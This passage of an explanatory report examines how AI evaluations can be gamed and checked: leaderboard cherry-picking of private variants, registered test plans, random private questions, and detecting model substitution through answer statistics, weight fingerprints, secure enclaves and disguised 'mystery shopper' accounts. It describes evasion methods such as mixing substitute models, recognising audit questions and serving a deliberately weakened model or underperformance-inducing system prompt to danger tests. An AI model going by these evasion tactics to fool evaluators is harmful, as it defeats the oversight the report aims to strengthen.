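Ten points is a realistic value for $\sigma$. For a model that wins about half its contests, the standard error of an Elo-type rating after $n$ votes is roughly $347/\sqrt{n}$. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes, the minimum that Arena now requires.

Singh and colleagues investigated how much developers had used this opportunity. Some of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They analysed 2 million contests and 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. To find the unreleased models, they collected about 5,800 contests between January and March 2025 and recorded the anonymous models' answers to questions about their identity. They counted 27 private variants from Meta just before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta's total was 43 when they included LMArena's separate leaderboard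 for images. They found none from academic laboratories.

The paper's estimates of the advantage are inconsistent. A summary box puts the gain from ten variants at about 100 points, but the main text puts the gain from twenty at about 50. The formula above implies a standard deviation of 65 points for the first figure and 27 for the second. Chance error in the votes is much smaller than either, so the variants would also have to differ in quality.

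They also tested the effect on the site itself by entering two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different checkpoints of a larger Cohere model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary variance, and that the identical copies' ratings were within each other's margins of error. It estimated that the advantage was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it fell to zero as new votes came in.

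Arena is right on both points, but the overlapping margins don't refute the complaint, because a developer that picks the best of many ratings benefits from this chance variation. Arena's figure of 11 points for 50 tests implies a standard deviation $\sigma$ of about 5, so on chance error the two sides disagree only about the size of $\sigma$ and how quickly new votes correct the rating. If a variant's rating is 15 points too high after 2,000 votes, and Arena then weights 2,000 new votes equally with the old ones, the excess falls to about 7.5 points.

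Fresh votes don't remove an advantage that comes from real differences between the variants. Arena sees helping developers find the version people like best as a benefit of private testing. That defence is fair if the claim is only that Arena's voters prefer the model, but weaker if the rating is supposed to measure general ability, as Meta's chatty experimental version of Llama 4 demonstrated. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) complained that Arena's first replies had not addressed the cherry-picking problem. He wanted a footnote beside each leading model giving the number of variants its developer had tested and all their scores. Readers could then use the table above to estimate the excess.

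The two sides also disagreed about whether the practice was secret. Singh and colleagues described an unstated policy that only a few developers knew about. Arena pointed out that its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and LMSYS, which then ran the site, did publish a section on them (LMSYS, 2024). But Arena also promised to say explicitly that every developer may test several variants, which suggests that the old text had left this unclear.

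Singh and colleagues proposed that LMArena publish every score permanently and limit each developer to testing perhaps three variants at a time. With $\sigma$ at 10, going from 27 variants to three would cut the expected excess from 20 points to 8.5, although a developer could still test one batch after another. Arena adopted neither proposal. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers may test as many variants as the system can handle, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant before its rating settles. If they then release a tested model, Arena marks its score as preliminary until it has "enough" fresh votes. In 2025, Arena had promised a threshold of 2,000 fresh votes for models whose developers had tested more than ten variants in parallel.

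### A requirement that the public can use the model

A high score doesn't help customers if they can't get the model that earned it. Arena now lists only models that people around the world can download, reach through an API or use in a public service. It makes an exception for a model that will come out within two weeks, if the developer announces this publicly and confirms in writing that the tested version is identical to the one it will release. The developer must keep the model available for at least 30 days. If the developer breaks these conditions, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can be retested.

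This text is undated but appears to be newer than Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* of 30 April 2026. The April rules already included the written confirmation and the 30 days. They also let a developer choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. The undated text no longer mentions this option. Without changing the model's weights, a developer could have used such a prompt to get the long, friendly answers that voters like.

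The written confirmation is an attestation, a formal statement by the company that the evaluator may be unable to check. The period of public access makes a false attestation riskier for the company, because anyone can compare the released model with the test conversations.

ARC Prize also requires a company whose API it tests to earn more than $10 million a month, on the theory that a business with so many customers needs a model that is good at more than puzzles. ARC Prize tests some models before release, but it publishes the results no later than 30 days after release and sponsors can't delay them, so a developer that releases a model can't suppress a bad result.

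None of this helps with a test for dangerous capabilities before release, since the public can't yet use the model. Quill and Marlow could still write the same conditions into a contract. Marlow would confirm that it planned to release the tested version, and Quill would repeat part of the test afterwards.

### A test plan registered in advance

Quill could also write down the checkpoint, harness, token budget, number of runs and scoring rule before the test and deposit the document with a third party, so that nobody could change the plan after seeing the results. The plan should also cover how Marlow chose the checkpoint, because a developer can do a lot of selecting before the evaluator arrives.

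*Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of selection in models that make predictions about people, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan. Many models can be almost equally accurate overall and still disagree about individuals. A lender that wants to reject a particular applicant can train thousands of models honestly and keep an accurate one that happens to reject that person. It can also train one model and edit its parameters.

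To measure the effect of choosing among models, the researchers trained between 2,398 and 2,782 models on each of four datasets. They kept those whose error was no more than 1 per cent above that of a reference model, which they had selected without any particular person in mind. For 12.8 per cent of applicants in a home-loan dataset, at least one of these models reversed the reference model's decision. In a small German credit dataset, the figure was 48.5 per cent. Requiring the models to do well on several performance measures reduced these figures to 9.3 and 35 per cent.

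They then worked out which audits would detect each kind of manipulation:

| What the auditor receives | Edited parameters | Choice among honestly trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and outputs | Undetected | Undetected |
| The above and black-box testing | Undetected | Undetected |
| The above, training data and code | Detected | Undetected |
| The above and a registered search plan | Detected | Detected |

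An auditor who has the training data and code can detect edited parameters by retraining the model and comparing the results. Retraining doesn't show whether the developer trained several models and picked one, because the chosen model did come from that data and code, and the auditor can't see the rejected models. A registered plan states in advance which models the developer will train and how it will choose between them, so an auditor can check whether the final model follows from the plan.

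The table is based on reasoning, since no auditors took part in the study. It also assumes that fear of penalties will keep developers from submitting false documents. Applying the table to capability evaluations extends it further, but the logic is the same. Marlow could train twenty versions of its model on slightly different data, find one that scores 69 per cent on PatchTest and submit it for the danger test. That model would be genuine, and the code would reproduce it exactly.

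A dishonest developer can get around registration by first searching for the model it wants, then registering a plan that it knows will lead to that model. Quill can limit this by choosing its test questions after the registration date. Marlow would then know how the model did on the old questions but not how it would do on the new ones. This removes lucky scores, but it doesn't remove a real weakness that Marlow had found and selected for.

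Chou and colleagues think registration takes little effort for a single analysis, such as expert evidence in a court case, but suits products poorly when companies update them continually. They recommend keeping dated versions of those products, so that people can settle a dispute using the model that was in use at the time. None of the 54 laws, regulations, guidance documents and standards they reviewed required registration.

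### Random questions from a private test

Even a perfectly secret test covers only part of what users need, and developers who know which part can neglect the rest. Truong, Wang and colleagues analyse this as a game in *Strategic Evaluation*. The evaluator announces how it will select tasks, the developer trains a model to get the best score, and the evaluator then draws the tasks.

Suppose Quill has tests for three programming languages, while Marlow's customers use eight. If Quill publishes its three, Marlow will concentrate on them. If Quill says only that it will draw a task at random from a private collection, Marlow has to prepare for every language it thinks might be included. Quill can then encourage work on languages it can't test, as long as Marlow doesn't know how small the collection is.

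Truong and colleagues prove a limit on how much society loses when the developer trains for the test:

$$\text{loss} \le 4B \cdot \mathrm{TV}(\mu, \tilde{\pi})$$

Here $\mu$ is the real importance of each task and $\tilde{\pi}$ is the developer's belief about which tasks might appear. $\mathrm{TV}$ is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. $B$ is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on one task. The loss is zero if the probability the developer assigns to each task equals that task's importance.

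Repeated testing weakens the effect. If the developer starts with that ideal belief, and the evaluator reveals $k$ tasks in each of $t$ rounds from a universe of $|F|$ tasks, the limit becomes

$$\text{loss after } t \text{ rounds} \le 4B\,\frac{kt}{kt + |F|}$$

With 400 tasks and eight revealed in each round, the fraction reaches one half after 50 rounds. Revealing one task per round would keep it at 11 per cent, but a score based on a single task is very noisy, since the variance of a score based on $k$ tasks is proportional to $1/k$. The evaluator can avoid this trade-off by continually adding material that its test does not yet cover, for example from users' reports of failures.

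In their simulation with 400 tasks based on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge benchmark, the loss kept growing without corrections but rose and then fell with them, as predicted. However, the plotted losses are only a few thousandths of a point on a scale from 0 to 1, so the simulation supports the direction of the effect more than its practical importance.

The theory also assumes a developer that wants a high score and improves its model to get one, whereas Marlow wants a low score on a danger test. To get one on random questions, Marlow would have to weaken its model on every task that might appear. That would be a large loss if it had to sell the same model, but a small one if it could lend Quill a different model.

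### Who owns the private test

The people who know the hidden questions may have reasons to favour a developer. Bansal and Maini (2024), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, point to companies such as Scale AI, which sells training data to developers and also ranks their models on private tests. Such a company might choose questions that suit its customers. Even if it doesn't, the same staff may write the training answers and judge the test, and they will tend to prefer models that have learned their style.

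Bansal and Maini simulated this with language models in place of the staff. They trained one copy of a Mistral model on answers from GPT-4o and another on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then had GPT-4o and Claude each judge both copies on 805 questions. Claude preferred the copy trained on its own answers in 61 per cent of cases, while GPT-4o chose each copy about equally often. The copy trained on GPT-4o's answers had an Elo rating of 1003 with GPT-4o as judge and 959 with Claude. That 44-point difference is larger than the excess expected from testing 50 equally good variants, but one experiment without human judges can't establish how biased real companies are.

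Organisers have adopted some safeguards. ARC Prize discloses its donors, some of which are AI developers, and excludes staff with an interest in a developer from decisions about testing that developer. Epoch AI sells access to the programs that check solutions to *FrontierMath*'s open problems, and promises all buyers the same access. Epoch also states on its main benchmark page that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

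Disclosure doesn't let outsiders inspect the questions, so errors can go unnoticed even when nobody is biased. In June 2026 Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42 per cent of FrontierMath's problems. Only twelve of the 338 problems now in the set are public, so outside mathematicians have little chance of finding any remaining errors. ARC Prize has an independent academic panel review its methods, but the panel doesn't check every result.

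## Checking that the tested model is the model in use

Model substitution means giving the evaluator a different model from the one users receive. Marlow can promise in writing to release the version it submits, as Arena requires of its entrants, but Quill couldn't tell from the promise alone whether Marlow had kept it. To detect substitution, Quill has to decide which differences matter and then compare the two systems.

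### What "the same model" means

Two systems sold under one name may have different weights. Meta's chat version of Llama 4 was a specially tuned model, and a provider could also serve an older release or a smaller model from the same family.

The tested model and the model in use may have the same weights at different numerical precisions. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. Rounding the weights to fewer bits, called quantization, lets a provider run the model on fewer chips, but it changes some of the answers.

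The harness can differ too. One customer's service may add a long system prompt to each request, while another's may cut off documents after a certain length. The safeguards can also differ, because a developer may train one version to refuse dangerous requests or put a filter in front of it.

The claim determines which of these must match. For an advertised PatchTest score, all four should match. For a danger test, the harness and safeguards may differ, but the tested model must still be as capable as the released one, or the result is not evidence about the release.

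### Comparing scores

Once Marlow 4 is on sale, Quill can buy access as a customer, put questions to both endpoints and compare the scores. An endpoint is one provider's connection to one model. If the true accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of questions that each endpoint must answer is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 keeps the rate of false alarms at the usual 5 per cent. The 0.84 gives the test 80 per cent power, which means that it will detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. For accuracies of 80 and 75 per cent,

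$$n \approx \frac{7.85 \times 0.3475}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}090$$

PatchTest has only 300 programs, so Quill would have about a 31 per cent chance of detecting a five-point drop. The formula assumes that the two endpoints answer different questions. Giving both the same questions would improve Quill's chances, because hard questions would then count against both equally. If the endpoints disagreed on 15 per cent of the questions, about 460 questions would be enough.

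Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* describes how that benchmarking company compares providers that host the same model. The company first runs the model on its own machines as a reference, using the settings that the model's developer recommends. It then gives every provider's endpoint three sets of tasks:

| Task set | Questions | Repeats | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
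| Using software tools | 500 | 3 | 1,500 |
| Hard exam questions | 250 | 10 | 2,500 |
| Questions on long documents | 25 | 10 | 250 |

The three sets count equally. Artificial Analysis expresses the result as a percentage of the reference score and uses the variation between repeats to calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval. It describes the endpoint as "within range" if the interval includes 100 per cent.

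A provider within range has not shown that it serves the same model, because an imprecise measurement can also put it within range. Suppose two endpoints both score 96 per cent of the reference, one with an interval from 94 to 98 and the other with an interval from 91 to 101. Only the second is within range, and only because its interval is wider. For the same amount of variation, three repeats also produce wider intervals than ten.

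A low score doesn't prove substitution. Artificial Analysis lists quantization, limits on answer length, truncated documents and faulty handling of tool requests among the possible causes. Even a low number of bits can be correct. The reference for DeepSeek V4 Pro mixes 4-bit and 8-bit formats because that is the model's native precision.

Each result also covers only the date of the test. Artificial Analysis repeats its tests on a schedule and when a provider asks, so a provider that requests a rerun knows a test is coming. The method depends on published weights, because otherwise only the developer can run the reference.

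Benchmark scores are too coarse to detect some substitutions. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 8-bit versions of themselves. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, Llama 3 70B scored 78.17 per cent and its 8-bit version 77.84. According to the formula, Quill would need about 247,000 questions per endpoint to tell those accuracies apart. Such a substitution can matter for safety even if a customer might not mind losing a third of a point, because two models with the same average can behave differently on safety-relevant requests.

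### Comparing the answers themselves

A score reduces each answer to right or wrong and discards everything else. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used the full text instead. Their method works as follows:

1. The auditor sends the same prompts to both endpoints, with the same settings, and collects several answers to each prompt.
2. The auditor measures how closely answers from the same endpoint resemble each other, and how closely they resemble answers from the other endpoint.
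3. The auditor works out how large a difference chance would produce. One way is to mix all the answers together, deal them into two random groups and measure again, perhaps a thousand times.
4. If the real difference is larger than 95 per cent of the random ones, the auditor concludes that the endpoints differ.

The distance between the two endpoints' answer distributions, $P$ and $Q$, is the maximum mean discrepancy:

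$$D(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim P}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P,\,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')]$$

The function $k$ measures how similar two answers are. The most successful version counted the positions where both answers had the same token.

Suppose the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", and one endpoint answers "yes" 70 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. Two answers from the first endpoint agree with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$. Two answers from the second agree with probability 0.50, as do one answer from each endpoint. The distance is $0.58 + 0.50 - 2 \times 0.50 = 0.08$. It would be zero if both endpoints answered "yes" equally often.

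Gao and colleagues tried the method on models they had altered themselves. They used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, and 10 answers per prompt. At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent against quantization and watermarking (hiding a statistical pattern in text to mark it as machine-made). It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It also detected fine-tuning, or additional training, more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. A developer that gave a checkpoint some last-minute training for PatchTest might therefore leave traces in answers unrelated to programming.

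The researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. The researchers flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions, to avoid penalising a normal choice of precision. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Every model hosted by Perplexity, an AI search company, failed, and on the Wikipedia task its Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, and states that the company didn't see the results before publication.

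The test shows whether two endpoints differ, but not whether one is worse. On a set of programming problems, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39 per cent of the variation in their accuracy gap. Most of this research concerns providers that save money by giving customers a cheaper model, but the test works equally well in the other direction and would detect Marlow giving Quill a weakened model before a danger test.

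### How a provider can evade the comparison

A provider that expects an audit can mix the models. If it sends a fraction $\rho$ of requests to a substitute $P'$ and the rest to the genuine model $P$, the distance shrinks with the square of the fraction:

$$D(P, Q_\rho) = \rho^2\, D(P, P')$$

If a provider sends one request in five to the substitute, the distance is a twenty-fifth of what it would be if every request went there, and the auditor needs roughly 25 times as many answers to detect the substitution. Cai and colleagues confirmed the problem by mixing answers from ordinary and 8-bit Llama models. When a fifth of the answers came from the 8-bit version, the test flagged the mixture about as rarely as it would flag an honest provider's answers.

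They also got poorer results than Gao and colleagues when there was no mixing. On smaller models, the test detected a complete switch to an 8-bit version less than 20 per cent of the time. They estimated the results expected by chance by shuffling answers, whereas Gao and colleagues mostly drew fresh answers from the reference, which can give the test more power. That difference probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since Gao and colleagues saw the same trends with both methods. Quill should therefore try the test on substitutions it has made itself before relying on a pass.

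A provider can also recognise the audit. It might keep a list of well-known benchmark questions, answer those with the genuine model and answer all others with a cheaper one. Asking the model for its name doesn't help, because the provider can write a false name into the system prompt.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) addresses the possibility that a provider recognises some of the questions. It compares the endpoints separately on each prompt, which gives a p-value $p_j$ for each of the $J$ prompts. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. The Cauchy combination test then merges them. With equal weights, the formula is

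$$T = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\tan\bigl[(0.5-p_j)\pi\bigr], \qquad p = 0.5 - \frac{\arctan T}{\pi}$$

Suppose a provider recognises nine out of ten prompts and answers them with the genuine model, giving each a p-value of 0.5. It answers the tenth with a substitute, giving a p-value of 0.001. The average p-value is 0.45, which is unremarkable, but the combined p-value is 0.01, which is strong evidence of a difference. No such test would detect a developer that altered only a few answers to questions outside the audit.

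Log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives to possible tokens, would give an auditor a stronger signal because they are sensitive to small changes in the weights. But the auditor needs a reference copy of the model, and the provider can stop supplying log-probabilities. When Cai and colleagues surveyed providers in March 2025, OpenAI supplied them for the 20 most likely tokens and Anthropic supplied none. The auditor also cannot insist on an exact match. In 100 queries with all randomness switched off, answers from commercial providers never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

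### Honest differences that look like substitution

A sensitive test will also react to changes that don't involve substituting the model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) measured how often an audit of 80 queries raised an alarm after different changes. The temperature setting controls how randomly a model chooses its next token.

| Change to the endpoint | Audits that raised an alarm (%) |
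|---|---|
| Slightly different temperature | 8 |
| Temperature of 1.5 or 2 | 30 |
| Temperature of zero | 60 |
| Reasoning effort switched between minimum and high | 61 |
| Different base model | 78 |

Small changes in temperature rarely triggered the audit's alarm, but a real substitution was only about 1.3 times as likely to trigger it as a change in reasoning effort. Quill would therefore have to establish that both endpoints were using the same reasoning effort before accusing Marlow of substituting the model.

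Some auditors deliberately ignore such settings. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest providers choose their own temperature, system prompt and limits on word choice, usually without documenting them. It therefore tests whether the answers fit the advertised model under any of a range of settings an honest provider might use. However, a wider range makes it easier for a similar model to pass as the genuine one. Marlow could make the test more precise by disclosing its settings.

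The choice of measurement also determines what counts as a difference. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) studied conversations in which a substitute model took over partway through. After four checked turns, its better methods detected 89 to 95 per cent of the substitutions at a nominal 5 per cent false-alarm rate. A method based on exact probabilities also rejected every conversation in which only the temperature had changed, which would help an evaluator checking the whole configuration but not one interested only in the weights. Classifiers, programs trained to recognise a model's style, were better suited to identifying the model, but they can miss small changes to it. When Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell models from their own 8-bit versions, accuracy stayed close to 50 per cent, about what guessing would achieve.

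### Comparing a closed model with itself

Quill has no reference copy of Marlow 4, but it can use one endpoint as the reference for another. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested resellers that claimed to offer well-known commercial models by comparing their answers with those from the official services. One reseller's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from OpenAI's on mathematics and science questions. The test covers only the sampled answers, so a pass would not have certified the reseller.

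Quill could save ten answers to each of 25 harmless prompts during the evaluation. After the release, it could collect ten more answers to each prompt through a customer's account, preferably an account that Marlow doesn't associate with Quill. This adds little work, since each set has only 250 short answers. If the two sets differ, Quill can ask Marlow to explain. If they match, Marlow has probably served similar systems through both accounts, at least for those prompts and on those days.

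Marlow could still change the model a week later. Quill could repeat the comparison, but each repeat of an ordinary test adds another chance of a false alarm. With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, 30 independent daily tests of an unchanged endpoint would produce at least one alarm with probability $1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 0.79$. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses e-values, measures of evidence whose average is at most 1 when nothing has changed. In a suitable sequential design, the auditor multiplies each day's e-value into a running product. If the endpoint never changes, the chance that this product ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

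Monitoring also has to be cheap, and *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reduces each answer to a single token. When asked for a random number, language models pick some numbers more often than others. An auditor can ask many times and use the pattern of answers to help identify the model.

### Publishing a fingerprint of the weights

A fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, identifies the model file itself, whereas statistical tests infer the model from its answers. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file of any length. Changing a single weight produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. Marlow can therefore publish the fingerprint of Marlow 4 without revealing the weights, and it can't later pass off another file as the original.

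Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, note that developers have an incentive to swap versions between the test and the release. They suggest that each version could carry an arbitrary identifier, so that an evaluator can tell versions apart without learning how they work. The evaluator must still trust the developer to attach each identifier to the right file. Someone who can compute a fingerprint from the file doesn't need that trust, but Quill never gets the file.

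If Marlow publishes the fingerprint of its 16-bit weights but serves a version quantized to 8 bits, the fingerprints won't match even if Marlow is honest. Accepting any file whose weights are close enough to the original is risky. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) shows that small, deliberate edits can stay within the normal rounding differences and still change the model's next word. It is safer for the auditor to repeat the conversion and require an exact match. For a closed model, someone with access to the original weights would have to do this.

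### What secure hardware can certify

Hardware attestation connects a fingerprint to a running machine. The weights go into a protected area of the processor, usually called an enclave, which the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. An attested test could run as follows:

1. Quill sends the processor a fresh random number, so that Marlow can't reuse an old certificate.
2. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software in the enclave.
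3. That software computes the fingerprint of the weights it loads.
4. The processor signs the fingerprints and the random number with a secret key that its manufacturer built into the chip.
5. Quill checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the fingerprints with the ones it expects.

The fingerprint of unknown software proves very little, because the software might load the declared weights and then answer with different ones. Cai and colleagues therefore conclude that the software must be open to inspection and that someone must distribute or verify the fingerprints of the weights.

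Cai and colleagues measured how much attestation slowed Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100 chip. With a single request, the enclave reduced output by 15 per cent. With 64 simultaneous requests, it reduced total output by 3 per cent and increased the delay before the first token by 16 per cent, from 68 to 79 milliseconds. A busy service could probably tolerate this, although one small model on one chip is weak evidence about systems that need many chips. Cai and colleagues consider adoption the main obstacle, because the provider has to install the system and agree to offer the certificates.

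The evaluator also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, as *Attestable Audits* (2025) states. If the manufacturer's keys leak or the chip's design is flawed, a valid signature may come from an unprotected machine.

The software around the chip can also have flaws. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security firm's audit of an enclave system that Meta built. The firm found 28 problems, eight of them serious. In one, the system loaded some configuration files after the processor had taken the system's fingerprint, so a malicious insider could have used them to run harmful code without changing the certificate. An attestation covers only what the processor measured. For Quill, the equivalent would be a system prompt that Marlow adds after the measurement, telling the model to do poorly on certain tasks.

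### Proving the computation without special hardware

A zero-knowledge proof replaces trust in the chip with mathematics. Marlow first publishes a commitment $C$, which is a fingerprint of the weights $W$ combined with a secret random number $r$. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$, it then proves that it knows values for which

$$\mathrm{Com}(W,r)=C \quad\text{and}\quad f_W(x)=y$$

The first equation fixes the model, and the second equates the answer with that model's output. Quill can check the proof without learning $W$ or $r$. If the model chooses tokens at random, the proof must also cover the random numbers. Otherwise, Marlow could generate many answers and provide a proof only for the one it preferred.

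The problem is the computing time these proofs require. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by MobileNet, a small image-recognition network. Researchers have since built proof systems for language models, but in 2025 Cai and colleagues still described the overhead as substantial for large models. At 41 minutes per proof, 1,090 answers would take a month of computing, and a long programming task involves thousands of predictions.

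These proofs also protect only Marlow. Its computers need the questions to run the model and build the proof, so Quill has to reveal its held-out test. An enclave can also hide the questions from Marlow.

### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

Bucknall and colleagues call this two-sided requirement mutual privacy. Let $P_M$ and $P_E$ be the information that the model owner and the evaluator each want to keep private, and $R_M$ and $R_E$ the information that each requires from the other. A mutual privacy problem exists when

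$$P_M \cap R_E \neq \varnothing \quad\text{and}\quad P_E \cap R_M \neq \varnothing$$

Quill needs to run the weights that Marlow wants to protect, and Marlow may want to see Quill's protected questions, for example to check whether an answer marked wrong was really wrong. Bucknall and colleagues argue that existing arrangements mostly protect the developer and neglect the evaluator.

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial in which the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights and Google couldn't see the evaluators' prompts. The tests ran in Confidential Space, a secure service within Google Cloud (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*).

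OpenMined, the non-profit that makes PySyft, gives more detail in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The parties submitted and approved the code and data through PySyft. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, first tested the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with unreleased prompts from the benchmarking group MLCommons. The Singapore AI Safety Institute then tested it with its own prompts. Google couldn't see the model's responses either. In 2024, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute had tried the same software with public questions and GPT-2, an old public model, so neither had secrets to protect.

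The pilot could avoid the kind of leak that forced ARC Prize to keep a separate semi-private set for commercial models. If the enclave works, an evaluator can use its most sensitive questions and still keep them held out for later tests. However, the developer cannot check the questions for mistakes, which matters because Epoch AI found many in FrontierMath.

The hardware evidence that Isaac and colleagues describe lets both parties verify that the model and the test data stayed private. In their post, they give no scores and don't say whether the evaluators received a fingerprint of the weights or whether the tested file was the one that served Google's customers. They refer readers to a technical report for the method and findings.

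The choice of model also made the trial less demanding. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) is dated 22 July 2025, and Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation* (2026) shows that a newer version existed by March 2026. Google was therefore not risking the secrets of its latest model or waiting for a result before a release. Google also ran the cloud service that hosted the test, so the evaluators relied on the enclave to keep their questions from Google. The pilot shows that double-blind testing is feasible with a commercial model, but it does not yet show that a developer will accept such testing when the result could delay a launch.

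### From the tested file to the user

Even if Quill gets everything that secure hardware can offer (a valid signature, open software and the fingerprint of the tested weights), Marlow could still serve its customers different weights on ordinary machines. To rule this out, Marlow would have to run the public service in enclaves too and attach a signed certificate containing the weights' fingerprint to each answer, so that customers could compare it with Quill's. Every update to the weights would change the fingerprint, and Quill's score would apply only to the old version. The certificate would also have to cover the system prompt and any filters, because customers use the model with those in place.

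A matching fingerprint wouldn't rule out special training for the test either, since Marlow could train its model on faults like those in PatchTest and then sell that same file.

In a danger test, the fingerprints may differ simply because Quill asked for the version without safeguards. If Marlow trained the refusals into the released model, the two files can't match, and a sensitive test of the answers should detect the extra training. Quill could instead compare the two versions' scores on difficult but harmless tasks that neither refuses. A large gap would suggest that Marlow had supplied a weaker model. Similar scores would be some evidence that the two versions have the same general ability, but Marlow could still have removed one dangerous skill from the tested version.

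## Unannounced and disguised testing

Quill can use a second account to compare the answers it received during the evaluation with the answers Marlow's public customers get. This works only if Marlow believes the second account belongs to an ordinary customer. If Marlow recognises Quill, it can send both accounts to the same special model, and Quill will find nothing wrong.

### Three things a developer may not know

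Marlow may not know when a test will happen, who is running it, or that it is happening at all.

In an unannounced test, the evaluator doesn't disclose the date in advance. This prevents preparation that Marlow can keep up only for a short time, such as running every request on extra hardware for a week, but not arrangements that Marlow can easily leave in place. If Marlow has permanently linked Quill's account to a special checkpoint, Quill will get that checkpoint no matter when the test takes place.

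Hiding the tester's identity solves that problem. Suppose Marlow knows that Quill will test the model in March, but doesn't know which of its 100,000 customer accounts Quill will use. Marlow can no longer single out Quill's account for special treatment. It could still improve the service for everybody in March and go back to normal in April, though that would be expensive.

In a disguised test, the requests look like ordinary work, so Marlow has no reason to think anyone is testing the model. Marlow could give Quill's requests special treatment only by giving it to all similar requests. Customers would then get it too, and Quill's score would be accurate.

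| What Marlow doesn't know | What this prevents | What Marlow can still do |
|---|---|---|
| When the test happens | A temporary effort around the test date | Keep a special model on Quill's account |
| Who is testing | Special treatment of Quill's account | Improve everyone's service for the test period, or look for test questions |
| That a test is happening | Any reaction to the test itself | Train on public test questions beforehand |

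Marlow should still know that such tests happen from time to time, because they can't deter a developer that has never heard of them.

### Buying access as a customer

Artificial Analysis, the benchmarking company, hides from developers both the date of its tests and the account it uses. In Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), a podcast interview, co-founder Micah Hill-Smith called this its "mystery shopper policy". Developers sometimes give the company a private endpoint for testing, and he pointed out that it may serve a different model from the public endpoint. The company therefore registers accounts outside its own domain and runs its tests of intelligence and speed through them. It tells developers that it does this. Hill-Smith said that none had ever had a problem with it, because they all want to believe that their competitors can't manipulate the results either.

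That reasoning works best for a public ranking, where one developer's false high score pushes the others down. A false low score on a danger test might let a rival release its model sooner, but it wouldn't lower Marlow's place in any ranking. Developers may therefore be less willing to accept disguised testers for danger tests.

The company repeats its tests until the margin of error on its main index is about one point either way, at 95 per cent confidence. If the private and public endpoints each have that margin, the margin on the difference between them is

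$$\sqrt{1^2+1^2} \approx 1.4 \text{ points}$$

A private endpoint that scored two points higher than the public one would stand out, but only if the tester ran as many repeats on the anonymous account as on the official one, which doubles the bill. Artificial Analysis earns money from private benchmarking for AI companies, so some of the developers it checks may be its customers. According to Latent Space, nobody pays to appear on the public website.

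Quill could do the same once Marlow 4 is on sale. Suppose the model solves 74 per cent of PatchTest through the account Marlow set up for Quill, and 62 per cent through an anonymous account with the same harness. With 300 programs in each run, the gap is about 3.2 standard errors, far more than chance would normally produce. But the first run sent all 300 programs to Marlow's servers, and if Marlow kept them, it could recognise them in the second. Quill would do better to split the 300 programs between the accounts, 150 to each. The same gap would then be about 2.2 standard errors, which only just passes the usual 5 per cent test.

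Testing through an anonymous account measures what customers get, which is also the aim of the speed tests in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology*. It is less useful for testing dangerous capabilities, because the account comes with the public safeguards. If Quill poses as a customer and asks for help breaking into a network, Marlow's filters may block the request and Marlow may close the account.

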